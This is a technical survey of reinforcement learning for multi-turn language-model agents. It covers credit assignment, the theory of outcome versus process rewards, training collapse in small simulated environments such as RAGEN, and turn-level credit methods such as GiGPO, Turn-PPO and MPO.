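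*The Variance of Thought* (2026) distinguishes finding a good action from recognising it. Finding one at a given point takes a polynomial number of samples, but estimating its advantage from final rewards takes a number exponential in the remaining horizon. Suppose a good first turn pays off only if the next 49 turns also succeed. If each succeeds with probability 0.98, the good turn leads to a reward 37% of the time. If the probability is 0.8, it does so about once in 56,000 rollouts. The exponential growth can therefore be manageable or prohibitive, depending on how reliable the model already is.

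### How a critic carries credit back

A critic can give an early turn credit before the final result is known. PPO combines the critic's predictions with the actual rewards through generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

δₙ = rₙ + γV(sₙ₊₁) − V(sₙ)

Aₙ = δₙ + γλ δₙ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₙ₊₂ + …

V(sₙ) is the critic's prediction at step n of future reward, rₙ is the reward at that step, γ is the discount, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. The value after the last step is zero. Each δ measures how much better or worse things turned out than the critic had just predicted, and λ determines how strongly later δs count towards an earlier step.

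A final reward enters only the last δ, so its direct weight in the advantage of a step k steps earlier is (γλ)ᵏ. With λ = 0.95 and γ = 1, this weight is about 0.6 ten steps back. The final reward therefore still reaches the early turns if each step is a turn, but if each step is a token, its weight 2,000 tokens back is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁵, which is effectively zero.

A good critic makes this direct weight less important. If a search raises the predicted chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, then δ is +0.4 at that turn, however far away the end is. In the ten-turn failure from earlier, suppose a perfect critic predicts 0.50 at the start and 0.05 more after each good turn, reaching 0.95 before the model misreads the date. Counting by turn, the advantages are:

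| How the advantage is computed | First turn (good) | Ninth turn (good) | Tenth turn (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward minus the group's average | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Critic, λ = 1 | −0.50 | −0.90 | −0.95 |
| Critic, λ = 0.95 | −0.23 | −0.85 | −0.95 |
| Critic, λ = 0 | +0.05 | +0.05 | −0.95 |

With λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel out, leaving the reward minus the prediction at that turn, so good turns are still penalized when the episode fails. This penalty evens out over many episodes. Of those that reach the ninth turn in the same way, 95% succeed and give it +0.10, while 5% fail and give it −0.90, for an average of +0.05. With λ = 0, the ninth turn gets +0.05 every time, but that value depends entirely on the critic, and averaging over more rollouts will not remove errors in its predictions.

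If the critic predicts the same value everywhere, as it may early in training, every δ except the last is zero. With λ = 0.95 applied per token, the early turns then receive no useful signal. In the Turn-PPO experiments, Li and colleagues had to keep both γ and λ at 1 when applying them per token, because even a tiny reduction made training diverge. When applied per turn, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well. The researchers trained the turn-level critic to predict the return from each turn onward, so the final reward affected its predictions for early turns almost directly. Many PPO programs instead build the critic's targets with the same λ as the advantages, so the final reward takes many updates to affect those predictions.

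Even with λ = 1, a critic supplies a baseline that changes as the episode develops, which GRPO lacks. Li and colleagues compared the algorithms on five combinations of model and task. GRPO's training crashed on three, while token-level PPO finished all five. But Wang and colleagues found GRPO more stable on the icy grid, probably because random slips make the value of a position hard for a critic to predict.

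### What rewards for every step would save in theory

Process rewards, which score each step, are one possible remedy. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) analyzes how much they help in theory, mainly when learning from a fixed collection of past episodes. In that setting, given suitable data, a learner that is given only each episode's total reward needs more episodes than one that is given every step's reward, but only by a factor polynomial in the horizon.

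The method fits a reward for each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible, then passes the fitted rewards to an ordinary algorithm. Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel, with one step scored too high and another too low. The Markov property limits this because many trajectories pass through the same state, and the first part of one can be followed by the second part of another. If the errors before that state varied a lot between trajectories, the errors after it could not cancel all of them. The data therefore have to cover each important state and action, but not each complete trajectory.

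If an episode has 20 steps, with one state and two possible actions at each step, and the data come from random choices, each action in the best sequence appears in half of the episodes, but the whole sequence appears in only about one in a million.

A language agent that keeps its full history loses most of this benefit, because different histories never lead to the same state and the last state contains the entire trajectory. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for models that treat each token as an action and append it to the context. For these models, covering states and actions amounts to covering trajectories. In the example, the data would again contain the best final state only once in a million episodes. The theorem is more encouraging for the icy grid, where different routes lead to the same square, than for a web agent with a growing transcript.

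Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how many extra episodes a learner needs when it sees only the total reward. When that total is a sum of step rewards, the number of episodes needed grows with the fourth power of the horizon, while the lower bound for a learner that sees every step's reward grows with the third power. The extra factor remains even in a simple chain with two actions and no randomness in the environment, so it comes purely from combining the step rewards into one total.

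They also studied outcomes that equal 1 only if every step succeeds, which is closer to a pass-or-fail agent task. The number of episodes needed can then grow as 2 to the power of the horizon. For 20 steps, their bound requires more than 260,000 episodes to get within one eighth of the best success rate. This is a worst case in which the data rarely contain a success. By contrast, a trained model that gets each turn right 98% of the time succeeds in more than a third of its 50-turn episodes, so its data contain many successes.

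Learning from outcomes can be hard even when episodes are short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied agents that collect their own data. Under a coverage condition similar to the one in the fixed-data result, using outcome rewards again increases the data needed by only about one factor of the horizon. But they also constructed two-step problems in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more episodes than learning from step rewards, with the number of dimensions of the reward function as the exponent.

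### Why practical training can still fall short

Jia and colleagues conclude that if process rewards work better in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms, not a lack of information in the outcomes. This is plausible because, unlike the procedure in the theorem, PPO and GRPO discard each rollout after a few updates and never fit step rewards to everything the agent has done. GRPO also ignores states that its rollouts share. But the conclusion applies only where the data meet the coverage condition, and data from an agent with a long transcript may not.

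The same paper gives one way to obtain step rewards without human labels. The advantages of any fixed policy can serve as process rewards. The expected total of these rewards for a second policy equals its gain in expected reward over the fixed policy, so using them doesn't change which policy is best. Restarting the episode from intermediate points and measuring how often it succeeds gives an estimate of these advantages. Several methods for crediting individual turns use this idea.

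Even when the final result is enough to judge an episode, the model may also be unable to produce a good one. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied a simplified language model that has to write one correct response of N tokens, with k choices for each. If the starting model writes the correct response with a reasonable probability, a simple policy-gradient method improves it efficiently from outcome rewards. If not, the number of responses it has to try can grow as kᴺ. With process rewards, it can search for each token separately, which takes a number of tries proportional to N × k. For 20 tokens with two choices each, that is about 40 tries instead of a million, ignoring factors common to both.

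They describe this barrier as computational, in contrast to the statistical result of Jia and colleagues. Even a learned reward function that scores responses correctly doesn't remove it, because the model still has to find a correct response. Their process reward is unusually informative, however, since it shows after every token whether the response so far matches the only correct one. Real agent tasks can usually be completed in many acceptable ways, and nobody has a perfect judge of each step.

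Staged training is another way past the barrier, because a model that learns to solve short tasks succeeds more often on slightly longer ones. Motwani and colleagues trained a model on chains of up to five problems, using only outcome rewards. It then did better than the original model on chains of six to eight, even when both models had 128 attempts per problem.

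## Experiments in small simulated worlds: how training breaks down

An agent that has improved during training can then get worse, sometimes until it solves nothing. Researchers call this collapse. Rare successes and noisy gradients can explain why an agent learns slowly, but they don't explain collapse. The clearest evidence about it comes from puzzles, games and simulated websites, where training takes so little compute that a team can train an agent, change one setting and train it again.

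### Early gains, then repetition

In April 2025, Wang and colleagues published the RAGEN experiments, which covered four environments:

- Bandit is a single choice between two options with names such as Dragon and Phoenix. Phoenix always pays 0.15. Dragon pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it is better on average although it usually loses.
- Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes a box onto a target. It cannot pull, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.
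- Frozen Lake is the icy grid from earlier sections. Only a third of moves go in the direction the agent chose.
- WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description.

The team trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the three games and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop. In each round, the model made 16 attempts at each of 8 prompts, with at most five turns per attempt.

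In Bandit and Sokoban, the agents improved and then collapsed with both PPO and GRPO, though the collapse came later with PPO. On WebShop, neither algorithm led to collapse within 100 rounds, perhaps because the model already earned fairly high rewards there before training.

The text the agents wrote in Bandit also changed. Before training, an agent associated Dragon with patience and strength in one attempt, and argued in another that Phoenix would probably give a higher reward. After 150 rounds, the attempts read almost alike ("My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon") and gave no reasons. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. The model trains on its own outputs, so a phrase that precedes a reward becomes more common in the next batch and is reinforced further. Dragon was the right choice, so the stock phrase did no harm in that game, but losing the reasons would hurt the agent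 in a task that required them.

Several measurements changed before or during a collapse. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same prompt dropped sharply around update 40, but the average reward didn't fall until about update 90. The gradient also spiked around update 90, and agents rarely recovered after such a spike. In Bandit, the spread was lowest around update 70, the reward peaked at update 120, and the gradient spiked at update 170. In Sokoban, the spread and the average reward fell together near update 10, so the spread could not be used as an early warning.

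A falling spread is an ambiguous sign, though. When rewards are 0 or 1, the spread shrinks as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%, and on Frozen Lake it shrank while the agent was performing near its best. In Bandit, an agent that always picks the safe option earns 0.15 every time, so its spread would be zero even if it had merely become cautious. A low spread does show that the attempts contain little for the next update to learn from.

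Wang and colleagues therefore ranked the prompts by how much their rewards varied and trained only on the top ones, where the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the attempts extended stable training from 100 updates to 140, and keeping half prevented collapse for the whole run. Filtering helped less with GRPO. It was hardly needed on WebShop because rewards there already varied a lot.

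The number of actions allowed per turn also mattered. Success in Sokoban rose from 12% with one action per turn to 34% with six, then fell to 22% with seven. An agent limited to one action in each of five turns can make only five moves, so part of the gain came from having enough moves. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop at seven to noisier transitions and diluted feedback. With 256 test puzzles, luck in testing is unlikely to explain a drop of that size, but a second training run might still turn out differently. When the same agents played Frozen Lake, success stayed between 18% and 21% for every limit from two to seven actions per turn.

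### Reasoning that earns nothing

In Sokoban, the agents' reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 updates. In Bandit, it fell from 66 to 18. The reasoning remained lengthier, at 31 tokens, in a version of Bandit where the names suggested the wrong option and the agent had more to work out.

Whether this is a loss depends on the task. In Bandit, agents that reasoned always picked the better option from a new pair of names, while agents trained without reasoning did so 81% of the time. In Sokoban, the two kinds of agent scored about the same (21.5% and 20.7%). When the team changed the symbols that represent the grid, the agents without reasoning scored higher, 26% compared with 19%.

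Wang and colleagues suspect that a sparse, delayed reward doesn't distinguish coherent reasoning from lucky trial and error. That would explain why good reasoning doesn't develop, but not why reasoning gets shorter. Hanna and Corrado's proof that an optimal agent stops thinking doesn't apply here, because these experiments did not discount future rewards. One possible explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that the training objective divides by length, so each token in a short successful attempt gets more weight than each token in a long one.

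The reasoning that remained was sometimes false. In one Sokoban episode, the agent stood below the box, with the target still empty, and wrote that it had reached the target and now needed to push it. Even so, it pushed the box up beside the target. Two turns later, after another muddled plan, it pushed the box into place and collected the reward, and the update reinforced the reasoning from all three turns. On Frozen Lake, a 7-billion-parameter agent gave a poor command but reached the goal because it slipped.

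Even the best of these agents were weak. The small model reached about 20% on Sokoban with the stabilised training, but 74.6% after imitating 1,000 solutions from a search program. On Frozen Lake, the two methods differed by only about one point. The Sokoban results are therefore evidence about how training fails when the agent has learned little of the task.

### Template collapse

Repetition is harder to notice when the wording varies but has nothing to do with the puzzle than when every attempt contains the same sentence. In April 2026, Wang and colleagues studied this less obvious repetition in *RAGEN-2*, mostly using a 3-billion-parameter model. The paper's version of Frozen Lake was also far less slippery, with 98% of moves going as intended.

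Developers often monitor training through entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's output is. *RAGEN-2* starts from a standard identity in information theory:

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

X is the context before the model reasons, and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning across all prompts. H(Z|X) is the variety among attempts at the same prompt. I(X;Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning reveals about which prompt it came from.

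Suppose there are four equally common prompts. The identity then gives these values, in bits:

| What the model writes | Total variety | Variety within a prompt | Dependence on the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same phrase every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of four stock phrases at random, whatever the prompt | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One fixed phrase for each prompt | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One of four phrases at random, different for each prompt | 4 | 2 | 2 |

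An entropy monitor measures how much the reasoning varies within a prompt. It would flag the single repeated phrase, but it gives the same reading for the four stock phrases as for the reasoning that is both varied and specific. Wang and colleagues call the stock-phrase case template collapse.

The mutual information can't be computed exactly for long texts, so the team estimated it by calculating how probable the model would find each reasoning text in a batch under its own prompt and under every other prompt in the batch. A sentence such as "the box is two squares left of the target" is much more probable under the puzzle it came from, while "I need to push the box to the target" is about equally probable under all of them. One score is the percentage of texts that are most probable under their own prompt, which would be 1.56% by chance in a batch of 64. Another takes the log-probability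 per token under the text's own prompt and subtracts the value under the average of all prompts. Neither score measures whether the reasoning is true, so a wrong description of the grid would still score well if the error were specific to that grid.

Without any remedy, the estimate fell early in training, before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best version of the estimate had a rank correlation of +0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The +0.39 correlation is moderate and doesn't show that better-grounded reasoning produced the success, because some of these runs differed in a filter that raised both the estimate and the success rate.

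### Why similar rewards might produce templates

The proposed cause involves regularisation, a second part of the training objective that does not depend on reward. It usually combines a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities (the KL penalty) with a bonus for unpredictable output.

When all attempts at a prompt earn nearly the same reward, the advantages are close to zero. Wang and colleagues show that the size of a prompt's task gradient, the part of the gradient that comes from rewards, is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards. The regularisation gradient has no such limit. On prompts with little reward variance, the update therefore comes mostly from regularisation, which does not depend on the prompt's content. When they sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the task gradient grew with variance while the regularisation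 gradient stayed flat.

The bound assumes that the advantage is the reward minus the average. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which scales up small differences. A low-variance prompt can therefore produce a large update from trivial differences in reward, unless the rewards are exactly equal. The update is still poor, but the cause is noise rather than regularisation.

Small environments allow a direct test of the causal claim. The team divided Sokoban prompts into quarters by reward variance and trained a separate model on each quarter:

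| Prompts used for training | Success | Estimated dependence on the prompt | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Nothing else differed between the runs, so the choice of prompts caused the gap. But the prompts differ in more than variance, because in a game the agent mostly loses, a low-variance prompt is often a puzzle it never solves. To separate the effect of variance from the effect of the puzzles themselves, the team kept every prompt and trained on only half of the attempts, those with the highest and lowest rewards. Success rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, which suggests that contrast between rewards helps even when the puzzles stay the same.

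As a remedy, *RAGEN-2* filters prompts by ranking them by reward variance and keeping the top ones until they account for 90% of the total. In one Sokoban experiment, this left an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8, and success rose from 12.9% to 23.6%. Across 40 comparisons of tasks, algorithms and models, filtering raised the best success rate in 30 and lowered it in eight. It also shortened each training step by 26% to 41% in one set of tests, since the update used less data. Filtering did not help when all prompts had similar variance, as on Frozen Lake with GRPO, where it discarded data more or less at random. Its advantage also disappeared when at least 80% of the movement in Frozen Lake was random, because the variance then mostly reflected luck.

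The size of the benefit is uncertain. The same model's success rate on Sokoban with filtering ranges from 24% to 38% across the paper's experiments, so a difference of a few points in a single comparison means little. The comparisons also use each run's highest success rate, so they don't show whether the agent maintained it.

A bigger problem for the link between templated reasoning and poor performance is that an agent can evidently improve at Sokoban while its written reasoning becomes more generic. When the team kept all prompts and only the extreme attempts, success rose but the reasoning's estimated dependence on the prompt fell from 0.83 to 0.20. In another set of Sokoban runs, the most successful agent solved 45% of the puzzles with an estimate of 0.36, while the unfiltered agent solved 17% with an estimate of 0.54. The agent trained with filtering by text length solved 16% with an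 estimate of 0.91.

The role of regularisation is also unclear. The original RAGEN experiments found that removing the KL penalty delayed collapse, as the theory predicts. But in *RAGEN-2*, runs that used the KL penalty or the entropy bonus as the remedy also kept their reasoning tied to the prompt, while the unfiltered baseline did not. If regularisation erased that connection, those runs should have lost it. The evidence that low reward variance harms training is much stronger than the evidence for how it does so.

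### When the format of a tool call breaks

An agent can also lose the ability to issue any command. In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two models of 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters on 300 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-V3, a benchmark in which agents call simulated tools for a user. Training with GRPO lowered the smaller model's score from 3.5% to zero and the larger model's from 12.5% to 1.5%.

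The outputs showed how this happened. Language models use control tokens to mark where a tool call begins and where a turn ends. Early in training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model kept tool calls and ordinary replies apart. Later, stray control tokens appeared in ordinary replies. By the end, the model mostly wrote a token that opens a tool call followed immediately by the token that ends the turn.

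Hao and colleagues argue that the model still had the skill but that the inflated probability of these tokens concealed it. They tested this on a second benchmark with unfamiliar tools. When the test used the same command format as the training, the collapsed model scored zero, compared with 31.6% before training. With a different format it scored 24.75%, close to the original model's 26%. This is good evidence that the damage was specific to the format, but only for simple tasks, because both models scored zero on the multi-turn part in the new format.

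Alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training worked. Whenever every attempt at a task failed, Hao and colleagues added the correct solution to a set that the model then learned to imitate. This raised the smaller model to 20% and the larger to 23.25%. Adding written reflections on the model's own attempts took the smaller model to 25.75%, but the larger reached only 19.5%. Other timings worked less well. Mixing correct solutions into the batch of attempts left the models at 1.5% and zero. Supervised training beforehand protected the smaller model, which reached 17.25%, but the larger one still collapsed.

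Much of the gain came from imitation, since supervised training alone had already brought the models to 16.75% and 20%. Imitation also made them dependent on the format they practised. On the unfamiliar format, the smaller model's score fell from 26% to 8.75% after alternating training, or to 12% with reflections. Both scores were well below that of the model that had collapsed.

Hao and colleagues recorded the order of events but did not intervene on the control tokens, so it remains unclear why the tokens grew in the first place. The models received positive feedback only for completing an entire interaction, and at a starting success rate of 3.5%, most groups of attempts probably contained no success. The analysis in *RAGEN-2* implies that the useful part of the gradient would be weak under this condition.

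### Reasoning that narrows or delays action

Two other accounts attribute the breakdown to the reasoning before each action. In *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on WebShop and on ALFWorld, the household game from the ReAct experiments. With GRPO, the smaller model solved 72.8% of ALFWorld tasks when it reasoned before acting and 83.6% when it acted directly. The larger model solved 77.6% and 86.8%, respectively. Reasoning did help models trained only by imitation, and it helped PPO-trained models in three of four comparisons.

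Zhang and Zhang attribute the GRPO result to "exploration contraction". Once the model has written that it should go to the kitchen, for example, it is almost certain to choose the command that goes there, so it tries fewer alternatives. They found that the action tokens had lower entropy when the model reasoned first than when it did not.

This measurement leaves out some of the variety. For an observation O, reasoning T and action A, the identity from *RAGEN-2* takes this form:

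H(A|O) = I(A;T|O) + H(A|O,T)

Zhang and Zhang measured the last term. Suppose an agent writes "search the kitchen" in half of its attempts and "search the bedroom" in the other half, and always does what it wrote. The last term is then zero, even though the agent explores both rooms equally. Reasoning restricts exploration only if different thoughts lead to the same few actions. Zhang and Zhang illustrate this happening, but their entropy figures don't establish it.

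Zhang and Zhang's remedy trains the model in two stages. The model first learns to write its action before its reasoning, with extra randomness in the action's key words, and then returns to the usual order. On ALFWorld, this raised the smaller model from 73% to 83% and the larger from 78% to 86%. Both models did about as well with no reasoning at all, so the benefit over omitting it is that the finished agent still explains its actions. Zhang and Zhang believe the agent also copes better with new tasks, but testing that would need a separate comparison.

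Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a nearly opposite problem in *T²PO*, which they call hesitation. Their models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, kept reasoning at length after it had stopped adding information, and repeated unproductive turns until the budget ran out. T²PO tracks a number that combines the model's entropy with its confidence in the most likely tokens. When this number stops changing over a stretch of reasoning, T²PO forces the model to stop thinking and act. When it barely changes from one turn to the next, T²PO discards the turn and has the model write it again.

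On WebShop, the 4-billion-parameter model reached 81.6% success with T²PO, versus 74.0% with the best rival method. The spread across three random seeds was 0.4 points instead of 8.2. Success fell to 73.3% without the early stop and to 63.7% without the repeated turns. Since the rival method reached 74.0% without either rule, neither seems to have helped much by itself. A fixed cap on reasoning length reached 79.2%. The experiment gives good reason to control wasted turns and reasoning together, but it doesn't isolate long reasoning as the cause of collapse.

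### One failure or several

These accounts seem to describe more than one kind of failure, because the same measurements move in different directions. Entropy is low when an agent repeats one phrase about Dragon and high when it varies a template. In search agents, *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) found that the probability of the model's own responses fell first, then entropy surged and the ratios between new and old probabilities spiked. Reasoning shrank in the RAGEN experiments and in all eight environments that *RAGEN-2* examined, whereas the agents in *T²PO* reasoned for too long. The starting models may explain some of this difference, because the Qwen3 models in *T²PO* already wrote long reasoning before agent training.

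Tool calls can also fail in opposite ways. Hao and colleagues saw the marker that opens a call become too probable, while *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes training that discourages tool calls. Its experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with code, using a version of GRPO that balances positive and negative advantages across turns. Under this method, the total credit for tool tokens is negative exactly when failed attempts contain more of them per turn than successful ones. Agents tend to retry after an error, and attempts with many retries more often fail, so even calls that ran correctly could be penalized. The model kept calling the tool about as often, but a growing share of its calls failed to run.

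The different symptoms could still share a cause, and low reward variance is the best candidate. It appears before several of the collapses, and changing it changes the outcome. But the strongest rival method in *T²PO* already discarded groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, and its results still varied widely between seeds. The penalty on tool calls arises in groups that mix successes and failures, so it doesn't require low variance.

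The evidence therefore suggests that training breaks down in more than one way. In most cases, a single final reward gives too little guidance about which tokens to change, and what goes wrong next depends on the model, the command format and the algorithm. *RTPO* (2026) argues that policy lag can add to the instability. A stronger test would apply each remedy to the other failures, for example by filtering prompts in the tool-calling task of Hao and colleagues. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a step in this direction by examining four design choices of the training algorithm separately in a common testbed.

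### Whether larger models fail the same way

In a small simulated world, researchers can vary one factor and hold everything else fixed, so they can establish that the factor has an effect there. Training on separate quarters of the prompts and varying the amount of slipping provide evidence that a single large training run cannot. These experiments show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in a model hundreds of times larger.

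Results may differ for stronger models. In RAGEN, larger models improved clearly on Bandit and WebShop, where knowledge from ordinary text helps, but only slightly on Sokoban and Frozen Lake. The tool-calling models of Hao and colleagues began with almost no successes to learn from. A stronger model would have more on the same tasks, but could face the same shortage on harder ones.

The few results at larger scale are suggestive. In *RAGEN-2*, filtering improved a 14-billion-parameter model on Sokoban by 4.6 points, so the remedy still worked at that size, though on the same puzzle. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports a collapse while training a system that includes a 35-billion-parameter model. Training broke down quickly when many examples came from the same trajectory and shared a long opening, and using only one turn from each trajectory fixed the problem. The paper relates this collapse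 to the Echo Trap, but its model predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions and does not act itself, so the resemblance is only weak evidence of how large agents fail.

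## Comparisons of methods for crediting individual turns

If a single final reward gives too little guidance about which tokens to change, one remedy is to give each turn its own advantage. Paying people to grade every turn would be slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for turn-level credit in what a training run already has: other rollouts of the same task, a critic's predictions, or the probabilities a language model assigns to text. Most tests use ALFWorld, WebShop or search questions, and most compare the new method with GRPO, which gives every turn in a rollout the same advantage.

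### Comparing actions taken from the same state

When an agent attempts one task eight times, the attempts often pass through the same room or web page, and a poor agent keeps going back to it. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these repeat visits in a method called GiGPO:

1. For every turn, take the reward that followed and multiply it by γ (0.95 in the experiments) for each turn of delay. This is the turn's discounted return.
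2. Across all rollouts of the task, group the turns at which the environment was in the same state.
3. Subtract the group's average return from each turn's own return to get a step advantage. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is optional.
4. Add GRPO's advantage for the whole episode:

A(turn) = A(episode) + ω × A(step)

The experiments kept the weight ω at 1.

The paper illustrates this with three visits to one page of search results in WebShop. In the first rollout, the agent opens the second item, finds that it is wrong, goes back, opens the first item and buys it. In the second rollout, the agent clicks through to the next page and never finds the product. If success pays 1, these are the only two rollouts, and nothing is divided by a standard deviation, the numbers are:

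| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step advantage | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the second item (wrong) | 0.86 | +0.25 | +0.75 |
| Open the first item (right) | 0.95 | +0.35 | +0.85 |
| Go to the next page | 0 | −0.60 | −1.10 |

The returns rank the two clicks correctly, but the click on the wrong item still gets most of the credit that the click on the right one does. Without the discount (γ = 1), both clicks would have a return of 1, because both came before the purchase.

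The grouping also doesn't account for the information the agent had. GiGPO treats both visits as the same situation because the page was the same, but by the second visit the agent had already ruled out the second item, and its prompt included its last two observations and actions.

Even so, GiGPO's gains over GRPO were large. Averaged over three random seeds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks with GiGPO and 77.6% with GRPO. On WebShop, it solved 72.8% with GiGPO and 66.1% with GRPO. Without the division by the standard deviation, GiGPO reached 75.2% on WebShop. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved by similar amounts. Removing either of GiGPO's two advantage terms made the results clearly worse.

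GiGPO costs almost nothing. The grouping and arithmetic added 0.54 seconds to a training iteration of about 363 seconds, or 0.15%. (The paper gives the cost as under 0.002%, which seems to be a fraction with a percent sign attached.)

The method depends on states recurring, and in ALFWorld more than 65% of them did. Early in training, over a fifth of the groups contained ten or more visits, because untrained agents keep returning to the same states. Late in training, most groups contained six to eight visits, because all eight rollouts were following much the same route. By then the agents were presumably choosing the same actions too, which leaves little to compare. If no state recurs, the step advantage is zero and the method reduces to GRPO. Feng and colleagues therefore treat GRPO's performance as a lower bound.

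### Training a critic on turns

A critic can value a state that the agent has never visited before, provided it has learned from similar ones. In Turn-PPO, Li and colleagues train the critic only at the points where the model is about to write, by reducing the squared error:

½ × (V(sₙ) − Rₙ)²

Here sₙ is the history at the start of turn n, and Rₙ is the discounted return from that turn onward. GAE then treats each turn as one step and assigns the same advantage to every token in the turn.

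Turn-PPO also changes how PPO limits the size of an update. Ordinary PPO clips the probability ratio of each token, while Turn-PPO multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in a turn and clips the product. If each token in a 200-token turn becomes 0.1% more probable, the product is 1.22, which exceeds the usual limit of 1.2. Li and colleagues observed much more clipping with Turn-PPO and believe that it made training steadier.

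On WebShop, a 3-billion-parameter model earned an average reward of 0.75 with Turn-PPO, 0.73 with token-level PPO and 0.72 with GRPO. The gap between Turn-PPO and token-level PPO was wider on Sokoban, where the same model scored 2.29 with Turn-PPO and 1.93 with token-level PPO, and a 7-billion-parameter model scored 3.74 and 2.90. Each setting has a single reported score, so the WebShop differences could easily be due to chance. The Sokoban differences are harder to attribute to chance, but the experiment changed both the critic and the clipping, so either could have caused them.

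The main weakness of using a critic is that it can learn too slowly. Li and colleagues found that training stalled or diverged unless the critic's learning rate was five to ten times the policy's. The critic also learned best when every rollout in a batch came from a different task, whereas GRPO improved with more rollouts per task. A critic is a second language model to store and train, although training it on turns takes no more compute than training it on tokens.

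Feng and colleagues' baselines show that a critic's usefulness can depend heavily on the model. On ALFWorld, PPO scored far below GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (54.4% against 72.8%) but slightly above it with the 7-billion-parameter model (80.4% against 77.6%). The smaller critic may not have learned enough in 150 iterations.

### Credit between turns and within them

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue for turn-level credit based on a critic's predictions in 2,048 rollouts from one training run of a search agent. The predictions varied more between turns than within them in 93.8% of the rollouts. In the median rollout, 89.5% of the variance was between turns.

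These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the rollouts had only eight turns on average, and anything that drifts over a long sequence will differ more between eighths of the sequence than within them. If a prediction rose in a straight line through eight equal turns, 98% of its variance would lie between turns. For a random walk unrelated to the turns, the share would be about 87%. The jumps at turn boundaries in the paper's plots are better evidence, but the paper plots only two rollouts.

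The method, MPO, first computes a turn advantage with GAE, as Turn-PPO does. It then computes a local advantage for each token from changes in the critic's predictions inside the turn, and combines the two:

A(token) = A(turn) + β × (A(local) − average A(local) in that turn)

Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.4 and contains three tokens with local advantages of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. With β = 1, the tokens get +0.6, +0.4 and +0.2. The local correction redistributes credit within the turn but keeps the average at +0.4.

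Ren and colleagues tested MPO on several benchmarks, including BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult research questions with a fixed collection of web documents to search. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 48.1% of the questions with MPO, 40.9% with token-level PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. The best of the other methods reached 43.8%. A 30-billion-parameter model reached 50.3% with MPO, compared with 45.2% with PPO and 41.8% with GRPO.

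Turn-level credit seems to explain little of the smaller model's seven-point gain over PPO. With β = 0, every token in a turn gets the same credit, and the model scored 41.8%, less than one point above PPO. More than six of the seven points came from the correction within turns, where the critic's predictions supposedly varied least.

Each of these settings had one training run, and small changes moved the score by more than a point. Raising the turn-level λ from 0.80 to 0.85 lowered the score to 46.4%, while reducing λ to 0.60 gave 47.5%. There is no obvious reason for the small change to hurt more than the large one, so some of this difference is probably noise. Ren and colleagues evaluated each chosen model five times, but that doesn't show how much a second training run would differ.

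MPO depends on a good critic even more than ordinary PPO with λ = 1 does, because a λ of 0.80 per turn gives the final reward a direct weight of only 0.21 seven turns earlier.

### Measuring how predictable the answer has become

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates progress on search questions with known answers without using a critic. After each tool call, it calculates the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the correct answer given the rollout so far, since a useful search makes the answer easier to predict.

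Let dₖ be the gap that remains after k tool calls. It is the negative of the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant. The basic credit for the next call is

δₖ = ln(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A search that halves the gap earns a credit of 0.69, whether the gap was large or small, and a search that leaves the gap unchanged earns zero. The credits add up to the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first gap to the last, so an agent can't raise the total by adding searches that don't narrow the gap.

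A search may find a link that helps only after the agent opens it, so each turn's credit is a weighted average of its own δ and those of the next two turns, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. Turns near the end also get a share of GRPO's outcome advantage. The final advantage is the outcome advantage plus 0.2 times this turn credit.

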